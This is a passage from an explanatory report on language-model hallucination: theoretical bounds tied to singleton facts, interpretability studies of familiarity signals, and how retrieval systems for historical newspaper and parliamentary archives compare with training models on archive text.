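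The pattern also appears outside OpenAI's models. On Artificial Analysis' test, Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gives about four times as many wrong answers. A handful of models is too few to establish a correlation, but it is enough to show that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer invented answers.

A small rise in bluffing can cancel the benefit of a larger gain in knowledge. Suppose an archive lifts a model like gpt-5-thinking-mini from 22 to 27 percent accuracy. At the old bluffing rate of 33.3 percent, wrong answers fall from 26 to about 24 percent of questions. If the bluffing rate rises to 35.6 percent, wrong answers stay at 26 percent. A model that already bluffs 99 percent of the time has almost no room for such a rise, so the archive's benefit is much less likely to be cancelled.

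### Why a base model guesses

The best-known theory of bluffing is in a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang. It opens with a small experiment in which they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when Kalai's birthday falls.

Pretraining rewards a model for continuing text the way real text continues. A sentence that starts with someone's name and "was born on" nearly always ends with a date, and almost never with "I don't know". A model that doesn't know the date gets the lowest loss by spreading its probability evenly over all the days of the year. If software then picks one of those days, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude 3.5 Haiku, running as a base model, continued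 "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", though it had no information about any such person.

To make the argument precise, Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a classifier. They take a mixture of true statements and random false ones, in equal parts, and label as true any statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

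Here |*V*| is the largest number of acceptable answers to any question, and |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong ones. For birthdays, the acceptable answers are the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is 2/364, or about half a percent. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers above the threshold and how often those answers appear in real text. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because whenever there is a gap, the model could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down.

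A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will produce false ones, even if its training text contains no errors.

### The singleton bound

The result that matters most for archives concerns "arbitrary facts", which follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. It rests on these conditions:

- The questions in the training data are independent draws from some fixed distribution, and the error rate refers to new questions from that same distribution.
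- Each question has one right answer, which chance picks from a set of possible answers independently of every other question.
- Whenever a question appears in training, either the right answer or "I don't know" follows it.
- There is only one way to write each answer.

The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by *N*, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99 percent, any model trained on such data has

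error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Singletons matter because their share of the data estimates how much the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the examples in a random sample occur only once, the chance that the next draw will be something new is about 20 percent. On new questions, a calibrated model answers about as often as real text does, and almost every answer is wrong. The errors need not occur on the singletons themselves, since an ideal learner could memorize every one of them. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

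#### A million people, each named once

Suppose a model's training text contains 9 million statements of people's birthdays, and 900,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. A library then adds digitized parish registers that give the birthdays of a million more people, once each. The table assumes perfect calibration (δ = 0).

| | Before the registers | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
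| Birthday statements (*N*) | 9 million | 10 million |
| Singletons | 0.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Singleton rate | 10% | 19% |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 5% | 14% |
| Ideal learner's accuracy on 1,000 questions about people in the registers | about 0% | 100% |

Adding the registers nearly triples the lower bound, yet an ideal learner can now answer a thousand questions that it could only guess at before. Both can be true because the bound applies to questions drawn in the same way as the training data. Few of those questions used to be about obscure parishioners, but now one in ten is about the kind of person who appears in a parish register, and the many singletons imply that there are plenty of others who aren't in the training data. A fixed test, such as the library's own list of questions, doesn't change when the training text does, so the library can't use the bound to predict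 whether the model will give more or fewer wrong answers on its test. The bound does give a reason to expect that a base model trained on the registers will include many wrong birthdays for parishioners if it writes more text like them.

Real archives also violate the theorem's assumptions. If the registers list everyone in the province, they aren't a random sample, and a million singletons are no evidence that anyone is missing. The bound is also usually uninformative for small collections. With only 10,000 statements, the term (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* is about 0.9, which usually puts the bound below zero.

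Including every register entry ten times would reduce the singleton rate to 4.7 percent, but the formula for the bound would no longer apply because the copies aren't independent draws. The registers would still omit as many people as before. Repetition is a good way to teach the model what the registers contain, but it gives no reason to expect better behaviour about people they omit.

### What later training can change

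The bound applies to calibrated models, and a chatbot doesn't have to be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program makes no errors if it answers only the questions in its database and says "I don't know" to all others. Such a program has a large δ, because "I don't know" is far more common in its answers than in its training text. Base models are usually well calibrated, but later training can make them less so, as it did with GPT-4. So the theory doesn't imply that the chatbots historians use must hallucinate.

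In practice, though, most of the tests that developers compete on reward guessing, because a wrong answer scores zero, the same as an abstention. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains an invention.

They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the required confidence in each question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90 percent sure. Without retraining the model, a library could ask it the same questions with thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent and see whether wrong answers become rarer as the threshold rises. If they don't, the model isn't adjusting its answers to its chance of being right, and adding an archive to its training data probably won't change that.

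### Miao and Kearns' experiments

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier version of the singleton bound, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. They began with bigram models, which choose each word based only on the word before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then had it generate 10,000 new ones. They varied how often facts repeated in the training data and counted how many of the generated records were false.

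As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. The error rate can be lower than the share of once-seen facts because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The theory predicted the direction correctly, but the share of once-seen facts alone would have been a poor predictor of the error rate.

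They then fine-tuned four small Transformer models (the type of neural network behind current chatbots) on fictional biographies. They measured how often each model made mistakes when prompted for a particular fact, such as someone's birthday, and how often it made false statements in biographies it wrote freely. In the smallest model, T5-Small, repeating 5 percent of the training examples ten times during the last third of training cut false statements by about 40 percent, while its recall of prompted facts barely changed. Without the repetition, its recall kept slowly improving, but it still made false statements often.

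This result is better evidence that accuracy and invention are separate than that repetition reduces invention. A model trained many times on certain biographies may simply write those biographies more often, a risk Miao and Kearns acknowledge. They also didn't count abstentions, so the experiment can't show whether the models became better at declining to answer when they lacked the information.

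In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repetition near the end of training increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8 to 10 percent. Saving an archive's rewrites for the end of a run might therefore backfire. However, Miao and Kearns repeated randomly chosen examples from text the model was already training on, so adding an archive of new facts might have a different effect.

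### Familiar names

If pretraining teaches a model to guess, later training has to teach it to stop. Researchers have found part of the mechanism by examining signals inside models.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models. They classed basketball players, films, cities and songs as "known" if a model got at least two details about them right, and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity at each word into many separate signals. One signal switched on almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones, in all four categories. For example, "Yellow Submarine" activates the first and "Turquoise Submarine" the second.

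The signals influence whether the model abstains. When Ferrando and colleagues boosted the unknown-name signal in the smaller chat model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed that signal from the model's weights, it abstained much less often. Boosting the known-name signal led a model to invent details about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in larger models. The signals were already present in the base model, so later training apparently taught the model to say "I don't know" using a distinction it had learned in pretraining.

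The Anthropic researchers found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its "can't answer" signals are on by default when a user asks a question, and signals for familiar names suppress them. Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport but answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. But when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. For a less prominent researcher, Josh Batson, it said it couldn't name a paper with confidence. Karpathy's name had partly activated the familiar-name signals, and Haiku abstained when the researchers suppressed those signals strongly enough. They had to push the signals quite hard to get such effects, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

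#### What this could mean for an archive

An archive could make names familiar to a model without teaching it much about the people who bore them. Suppose a developer rewrites a Havana prisoner's register entry a hundred times and trains a model on the results. The model learns his age, offence and sentence, and his name becomes familiar. If someone then asks for his wife's name, which the register doesn't give, the model may invent one, as Haiku invented a paper for Karpathy. Before that training, it might have declined to answer. This is an inference, because none of these interpretability studies added text to a model's training and measured how the signals changed.

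The best evidence that a model can recognize names it knows little about comes from Bielik, a family of Polish language models. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four of the models, which have 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on the names of famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Even in the smallest model, simple measures of internal activity separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

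The models' answers about the 42 famous athletes were much less impressive. From smallest to largest, the four models were right in all five attempts about 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the athletes. Under more lenient marking, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Small models typically identified the athlete and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the models refused twice and hedged once.

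Making a model larger is different from adding training text, so the Bielik results are only indirect evidence about archives. But they show that a familiarity signal doesn't help much unless later training teaches the model to use it to decide when to decline to answer. These models almost never declined, so the larger ones gave fewer wrong answers because they knew more.

Brzezinka's obscure athletes are closer to the people in an archive. Internally, the models processed these real but little-known people much more like invented people than like famous ones. If that holds elsewhere, an archive that mentions each person once probably won't make many names familiar to the model or teach it much. The risky range would be in the middle, where a name appears often enough to suppress "I don't know" but the particular detail doesn't appear often enough for the model to learn it. These studies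 don't measure where that range begins or ends.

#### Evidence against a simple fame effect

Familiarity alone isn't always harmful. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test of 2,925 questions that offer two scientists as possible answers. Models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if they simply preferred famous names. One GPT setting had an error rate of 8.2 percent in those cases and 13.5 percent in the others, and one Claude setting had rates of 17.4 and 34.2 percent.

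According to the study, models rely on associations between a person and something specific, such as a field, an institution or an award, and these can override the detail that decides the question. Karpathy's case fits this well, since his association with deep learning was enough for the model to credit him with a famous deep-learning paper. Archives are full of such partial associations. A trade directory, for example, links a shopkeeper to a street and a business, and a model could draw on those links to invent a bankruptcy.

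#### When the signal loses

A model may still answer a question when it has a good internal sign that the question has no answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters leaned toward answering just before they produced their first word. For each question, the researchers compared the model's most likely opening for an answer with its most likely opening for an abstention, such as "Insufficient evidence". On average, the models leaned toward answering 27 percent of the questions that had no answer. The rate ranged from 11 percent for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 41 percent for one of Google's Gemma models.

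In all ten models, a small set of components strongly influenced whether the model answered or abstained. Those in earlier layers built up a tendency to answer, and those in later layers counteracted it, often too weakly. A small add-on program that read these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default and cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

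Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as a failure of control more than of knowledge. They asked about unknowable things or passages with missing information, so the results don't show how the models would handle rare historical facts. But if the same weakness affects questions about those facts, more archival text would let a model answer more of them without making it more likely to abstain on the rest.

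A developer could instead tell a chatbot to abstain whenever the internal familiarity signal is weak. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that this makes a model abstain more often on little-known names, which are the ones that matter to a library. Abstaining on a weak signal would also do nothing about the Karpathy problem. The prompt used for every model in *KGHaluBench*, a 2026 benchmark, has a related weakness. It asks for a detailed answer if the model recognizes the person or thing, but a model can recognize a name without knowing the requested details.

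### New facts in fine-tuning

Researchers have studied the effect of new facts on hallucination most directly in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. In the standard reference, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that models became more prone to hallucinate as the share of new knowledge in the fine-tuning data rose. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of that work, the hallucination rate can fall at first and rise only later, so testing a model early in fine-tuning could give a misleadingly good result.

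*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two explanations from later research. One is that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses it saw in fine-tuning for other questions it couldn't answer. If those responses were all confident names and dates, it will produce a confident name or date. The other is over-generalization, in which the words of newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned that a Cuban court sent Candelario Villafaña to Melilla might then say that other prisoners were sent there too.

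In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed both learning and invention while training a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of fictional people. They tracked its predictions about people in the data and people outside it. The model first learned only general statistics, such as which universities were common. Its predictions then stopped improving for a while, and this lasted longer when there were more people in the data. After that, it began to learn facts about individuals.

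At the same point, the model became overconfident about people it had never seen. It favoured particular wrong universities instead of spreading its probability over the possible ones in proportion to how common they were. This preference was weaker than its preference for the right universities for people it knew. Of these experiments, this one is closest to adding an archive, because the training that taught the model about some people also made it worse at handling questions about others. But the model had no way to abstain, and its biographies all followed the same few patterns, so a chatbot trained to abstain may not behave this way.

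When the model was later fine-tuned on biographies of new people, its recall of the original people collapsed in the first few hundred steps, and it learned very little about the new ones during that time. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in some of the original biographies reduced the eventual loss but didn't prevent the initial drop. Zucchet and colleagues trace the damage mainly to the layers that store the facts, because the parts of the model that look them up hardly changed. If a library continues training an existing model on its archive, some new wrong answers may therefore be about people the old model knew well, so the library's test should include questions that the old model answered correctly.

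These results suggest keeping an archive's facts out of the instruction stage, or at least not filling that stage with confident answers to questions the model can't yet answer. They don't show that archives are harmful in pretraining, where a model sees new facts alongside enormous amounts of other text. If the imitation explanation is right, it would be better to pair questions the model can't answer with "I don't know". According to Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, including examples that encourage refusals improved the model's scores on factual tests. A developer would need to select such examples again after adding an archive, because the model may now know the answers to some questions the old examples taught it to decline.

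### Whether archive experiments count abstentions

The main experiments that added text to a model's training don't settle whether a model that knows more invents less, because they focus on accuracy. This is true of the Mímir and Yandex results and of WikiExpert's 23.5 percent accuracy on SimpleQA. The other 76.5 percent could be almost all wrong answers, as with GPT-4o-mini, or mostly abstentions, as with gpt-5-thinking-mini.

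Anyone who still has the models could easily count abstentions. Checking the familiarity inference would take one more measurement, which a library could add to a test comparing models trained on two different archives. The testers would pick people who appear once, ten times and a hundred times in one archive's training text, including the rewrites, and ask both models for details that the archive never mentions, such as a mother's maiden name. If the model trained on that archive abstains less often than the other, and the gap widens with the number of mentions, the archive has made the names familiar without making the model more likely to abstain when it lacks the answer.

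## How to answer from archives by retrieval instead

With retrieval, a model can answer questions about an archive without having memorized it. It could name the newspaper editor of 1887 from a single letter that was not in its training data. This avoids most of the difficulty of training a model to recall rare facts. But the search may miss the letter, or no such letter may exist, and in either case the model may answer anyway.

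Three research systems apply retrieval to historical collections. *TRACE* (Bian, Puren and Cafiero, 2026) describes a tool of that name for finding sources in French parliamentary debates and newspapers of 1887. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system built on 500,000 segments of Swiss newspapers printed between 1762 and 2001. *Reading Beyond OCR Noise* (Deshpande, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) describes one built on 200,000 pages in Punjabi, Hindi and English from the legislative assembly of the Indian state of Punjab.

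### From a scanned page to a cited answer

Once an archive exists as text, retrieval usually takes five steps:

1. Splitting. Software cuts the text into chunks short enough to give to a model. The Swiss system uses newspaper articles, and TRACE uses passages of up to 1,000 words that end at the end of a sentence.
2. Indexing. Software builds two indexes of the chunks. One lists every word and the chunks that contain it. For the other, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors.
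3. Searching. Keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, favours chunks that contain the question's words and gives rare words more weight. Meaning-based search turns the question into a vector *q* and looks for the chunks whose vectors *d* have the highest cosine similarity, *q*·*d* / (|*q*||*d*|).
4. Reranking. A slower model reads the question together with each of the best candidates (50 in the Swiss system) and puts them in a better order.
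5. Answering and citing. A language model receives the question and the top few chunks and writes an answer. If each chunk carries a record of its source, the answer can link to the page. The Swiss records include the issue, the page number and the position of the text on the scanned image.

The two kinds of search find different things. In TRACE, keyword and meaning-based search had only about six of their top 20 results in common. Bian and colleagues combine them with reciprocal-rank fusion, which gives each document the score

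score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank),

where the sum runs over the searches that found it. A document that comes third in one search and eighth in the other scores 1/63 + 1/68 ≈ 0.031, and beats a document that comes first in one and is missing from the other (1/61 ≈ 0.016). Fusion found 78.9 percent of the documents that historians would need, compared with 70.1 percent for the better of the two searches alone.

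### The early case for retrieval

Research from before these systems also found that retrieval helps most with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models of up to 20 billion parameters the 300 words of Wikipedia around the answer to each Natural Questions item. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on questions with few relevant documents in the training data. The models even did better on rare questions than on common ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Human annotators did too, probably because questions about rare facts tend to be simpler once the reader has the text.

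That experiment assumes a perfect search, so they also let BM25 choose three paragraphs from Wikipedia. With these paragraphs, models beat their closed-book scores at every level of rarity and no longer did badly on rare questions. How often BM25 found a paragraph with the answer still depended slightly on the number of relevant documents. Wikipedia has clean text and contains the answers to these questions, so both results are a best case for anyone with an archive.

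In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured both the benefits and harms of retrieval. They made PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, from a database of facts, and used monthly Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 got only 19 percent right. A model with 2.7 billion parameters did better when given a retrieved paragraph.

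Across the whole set, retrieval corrected 17 percent of GPT-3's answers and turned another 10 percent from right to wrong, for a net gain of seven percentage points. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88 percent of the cases where retrieval helped, but in only 14 percent of the cases where it hurt. A bad search result could therefore lead the model to give a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without retrieval.

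Mallen and colleagues therefore tried searching only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold. Their best score rose to 46.5 percent, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso and colleagues, 2024) refined the rule by also considering how common the type of fact is. For historical questions, an archive's system should search every time, because a rule based only on the subject's popularity would skip the search even for obscure facts about famous people. Goebbels is famous, for example, so the system would rely on the model's memory for his one remark about *Der Giftpilz*.

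### Old words, bad scans, dates and languages

An embedding model trained on modern text may fail to connect a modern question with an old term, such as "consumption" for tuberculosis. Bian and colleagues cite a study of historical weather records in which keyword search and reranking beat meaning-based search for this reason. In their own tests, keyword search did much worse than meaning-based search. On the Swiss newspapers, the two methods did about equally well. Since nobody can predict which will do better on a given archive, it makes sense to run both.

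Keyword search has trouble with bad OCR. In *Unlocking the past*, Chloë Farr told Garrido Fajardo that if a page splits "Vancouver" across two lines in two places, a search for the word will miss both. Farr is preparing the equivalent of 200 years of newspapers from Victoria, British Columbia, for retrieval.

Finding the right page may still be easier than these examples suggest. Deshpande and colleagues ran the same 200 questions over four transcriptions of the Punjab pages. The right page was among the top three results for 92.0 percent of questions with the best transcription, which had about 0.3 percent of characters wrong, and for 92.5 percent with their own, which had 4.3 percent wrong. A page has hundreds of words, so enough of them are usually transcribed correctly to match the question. Bad OCR causes problems when the misread word is the answer. A search for "Eva Hannan funeral"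 would find the old transcription of her notice, but a model reading that the service was at the house of "Clifford a eyo" couldn't supply the name Prevost.

The Hannan notice doesn't include a date, so a search for December 1910 will miss it unless the chunk carries the newspaper's date. TRACE can search by date and favours documents close to the target. It also widens the agent's date range by a day at each end, which should help with newspapers that report events a day late. However, date filters depend on the dates in the catalogue. If a library dates periodicals by the year the series began, a search limited to the 1960s will miss volumes of older periodicals from that decade.

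For archives in several languages, retrieval can succeed or fail depending on the embedding model. In the Punjab archive, the answer to a question in Punjabi may be on an English page. Of three multilingual models, MuRIL almost never found the right page, LaBSE put it in the top three results for 51 percent of questions, and BGE-M3 did so for 90 percent. These scores combine all 200 questions, so they don't measure how much accuracy is lost when the question and the page are in different languages. Still, they are far more encouraging than Gaber and colleagues' results on training across languages.

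### How well the archive systems work

None of the three studies has a separate count of false answers, the number that matters most for invented history.

| System | Search result | Answer result | False answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRACE | 85.6% of source documents in the first ten | Not tested | Not tested |
| Swiss newspapers | Ranking score of 87.1 out of 100 | Correctness score of 65.9 out of 100 | No separate count |
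| Punjab assembly | Right page in the first three for 92.5% of questions | Word overlap of about 0.35 out of 1 | No separate count |

#### TRACE

TRACE uses a language model as an agent that plans and runs its own searches. It splits a question into parts, each aimed at either the debates or the press. For each part, it alternates between searching and reading, and marks every chunk as accepted, rejected or held. It writes a short reason for each acceptance and rereads the held chunks at the end, when it has more context. Documents found through several parts of the question rank highest.

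Bian and colleagues tested TRACE on 1,752 questions about 3,386 documents. It did much better than plain meaning-based search, which put 73.4 percent of the source documents in the first ten results, and keyword search, which put 64.3 percent there. Nearly all of TRACE's advantage comes from complicated questions. When a question had one source document, TRACE found it 89.3 percent of the time and meaning-based search 87.9 percent. When a question asked for a comparison between sources, the figures were 67.4 and 30.2 percent. A library whose users mostly look up single facts could get nearly the same results from meaning-based search.

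Many of TRACE's errors were errors of judgement. Of the source documents it missed, it found 37 percent but rejected them as irrelevant, and found another 9 percent but never accepted them. It never found a further 37 percent, and it accepted the rest but ranked them below tenth place. A better search engine would therefore fix fewer than half of the misses. The test covers only one year and two newspapers, so the scores may not carry over to other collections. Bian and colleagues are building a second test to find out.

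#### The Swiss newspapers

Konstantinidis and colleagues added one component at a time and tested each version on 384 questions. For the scores in the table, the model received the top ten search results. The ranking score is 100 when the most relevant articles come first. Answer correctness has two parts: a language model judges whether the answer agrees with a reference answer (75 percent of the score), and the rest measures how similar the two are in meaning.

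| Search method | Ranking score | Answer correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword | 66.0 | 56.2 |
| Meaning-based | 63.7 | 54.7 |
| Both | 74.4 | 61.4 |
| Both, with reranking | 84.9 | 63.6 |
| Both, with reranking, on text that a model had corrected | 87.1 | 65.9 |

Reranking raised the ranking score by more than ten points but answer correctness by only about two, which is within the margin of error. The language model reads all ten articles, so their order probably matters less than whether the right one is there. Correcting the OCR text improved both scores when the system also used reranking, but without reranking it lowered the ranking score from 74.4 to 69.7. The researchers conclude that the answering model can often make up for OCR errors, so a library that only wants a search tool may not need to correct everything first.

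An answer that leaves out half of what the reference contains loses points, as does an invented one, so a correctness score of 65.9 doesn't mean that 34 percent of the answers were false. Five of the questions had no answer in the archive, to test whether the system would make something up. Five is too few to measure how often it does, and the published scores don't separate them from the rest.

#### The Punjab assembly

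In Deshpande and colleagues' system, a model checks whether the top search result is good enough to answer the question. If it isn't, the model rewrites the question and searches again. Allowing three attempts instead of one raised the word overlap between the system's answers and the reference answers from about 0.18 to 0.35. That is a large improvement, and the system could be fairly good even at 0.35, because correct answers score low on word overlap when they are worded differently from the reference.

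The size of the gain is uncertain because the study's retrieval scores are inconsistent. One score, the average of 1/rank for the first relevant page, was about 0.89 for a single search in the experiment on repeated searches, but only 0.81 for the complete system in the main comparison.

### When the search finds nothing useful

In the procedure that Deshpande and colleagues publish, the system goes on to write an answer even if the last permitted search hasn't found enough evidence. This is a serious gap. With no separate step for declining, the system declines only if the answering model writes that the pages don't contain the answer.

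Yandex measured how much useless documents hurt models' answers. Its engineers gave a model four example questions with answers, then a factual test question. In a second version, they added the documents behind the examples, plus documents related to the test question that didn't contain its answer. Scores fell by 30 to 40 percent in relative terms. For example, a model that answered 60 percent of the questions correctly from memory would get only 36 to 42 percent right with the documents added.

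Yandex attributes the drop to its training data, in which the answers to long-document questions always came from the supplied documents, so the model learned to rely on them too heavily. After the engineers added training examples with irrelevant documents, the drop shrank to 10 percent.

This test measures how many right answers the model loses, since it already knew many of the facts. When a fact exists only in an archive, the model can't rely on memory, and its likely error is to take the answer from a related document. For example, a search for Setsuko's diary in a collection of Pacific War sources would probably return documents about the Battle of Saipan, the same material that chatbots without the diary used to fill the gap.

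A rough calculation shows how much depends on the model's behaviour here. If *r* is the share of questions for which the search returns a passage with the answer, then

wrong answers = *r* · *w*<sub>found</sub> + (1 − *r*) · *w*<sub>missed</sub>,

where *w*<sub>found</sub> and *w*<sub>missed</sub> are the shares of wrong answers with and without such a passage. Suppose the search succeeds for 90 percent of the questions that the archive can answer, and the model answers wrongly 5 percent of the time when it has the right passage. The table compares a model that answers wrongly 60 percent of the time without the passage with one that does so 10 percent of the time. All of these rates are invented for the example.

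| Questions that the archive can answer | Wrong answers, model that seldom abstains | Wrong answers, model that usually abstains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| Half | 35.3% | 7.8% |

In the bottom row, even a perfect search would leave the first model with 32.5 percent wrong answers. Librarians already receive requests for letters that don't exist, so a test with no unanswerable questions will make a system look much safer than it is. The closed-series questions described earlier work just as well for testing retrieval. Testers should separately score questions the archive can answer but the search missed, because a better search can help with those but not with unanswerable questions.

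A simple safeguard is to require the model to quote a sentence supporting each claim, and have a program check that the sentence is in the retrieved text. This would catch invented quotations but not real ones about the wrong person. TRACE avoids the problem more thoroughly by returning documents instead of an answer. It accepted seven documents per question on average, and only about 40 percent of them were on the benchmark's list of sources. A historian who gets four irrelevant newspapers loses some time but doesn't come away with a false fact, provided they read the documents and not just the model's reasons for choosing them.

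### Retrieval compared with training

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) is the standard direct comparison of search and continued training. The researchers used Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023, which were too recent for the models to have seen. GPT-4 wrote 910 four-option multiple-choice questions from the articles. The researchers then gave three 7-billion-parameter models the articles through search, continued training, or both.

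| Share of questions right | Mistral | Llama 2 | Orca 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing added | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Training on the articles | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Training on the articles and ten paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Retrieval and training with paraphrases | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Retrieval did much better than training, and combining the two did worse than retrieval alone. The gaps were much smaller on older material, including questions about prehistory, but retrieval still beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons.

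The test favours retrieval in some ways. The questions came from the same passages that the search looked through, so the right passage was always there and usually easy to find. Ten paraphrases is also very little rewriting by later standards. Active Reading used far more, and its models answered Wikipedia questions as well from memory as with the document supplied, though this was not true for financial filings. Yandex's more recent comparison also supports retrieval for short factual questions, since a smaller model with web search did much better than a larger one without it. Ovadia and colleagues' format gave the models no way to abstain, so their results can't show which method leads to fewer invented answers.

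The practical differences matter at least as much to a library as accuracy does.

TRACE costs about $0.02 per question. Rewriting a million newspaper pages for training would cost at least $2.6 million at commercial prices, enough to pay for 130 million TRACE questions. The gap is wide, though running a small model on the library's own computers would make the rewriting far cheaper, and indexing a larger archive than TRACE's would cost more. Retrieval takes longer for each question. TRACE makes about 34 model calls, which take nearly three minutes in total, while the simpler Swiss system starts to respond in about 1.3 seconds. Training also reaches people who never visit the library's website, because the facts are in the chatbot they already use. Retrieval helps those people only if the chatbot's search can get into the archive.

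If an archivist finds that "Liuva 11" should be "Liuva II", the library can correct the text and replace one entry in the index. A model trained on fifty rewrites of the error will keep it until someone retrains the model.

A retrieval system can cite the page it used, and TRACE also records which search found a document and why the agent accepted it. Bian and colleagues haven't yet tested whether that record helps historians check sources faster or trust them more appropriately. A cited source may still be wrong, but the reader can see, for example, that a claim about Katyn comes from a Soviet commission in 1944. A model answering from its weights has no record of where a claim came from, and any reference it gives may be invented.

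A library can delete a document from its retrieval index within a day, while removing a fact from a trained model is difficult and can damage unrelated abilities. Libraries may need to remove documents because archives often hold material under agreements with donors, and old newspapers contain letters and reports that could hurt living people. Corey Davis, a librarian on the Victoria project, told Garrido Fajardo that poor search technology had until recently kept much of this material obscure. Better retrieval makes it easier to find, which is a risk as well as a benefit. Deleting a document from the index does not affect a model that a developer has already trained on it.

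Retrieval is weakest on questions that need many documents. A historian who asks which provincial newspaper changed editors most often in the 1880s needs a record of every change, and ten search results won't supply that. A table of editors extracted from the whole archive would answer the question better than either retrieval or training. Yandex points out that questions needing several searches take longer and fill the model's input with irrelevant text, and that knowing a subject helps a model write good search queries. The second point is the best argument for using both training and retrieval. A model that knows from training that a newspaper changed its name in 1884 will search for both names, while one that doesn't may report that the newspaper closed.
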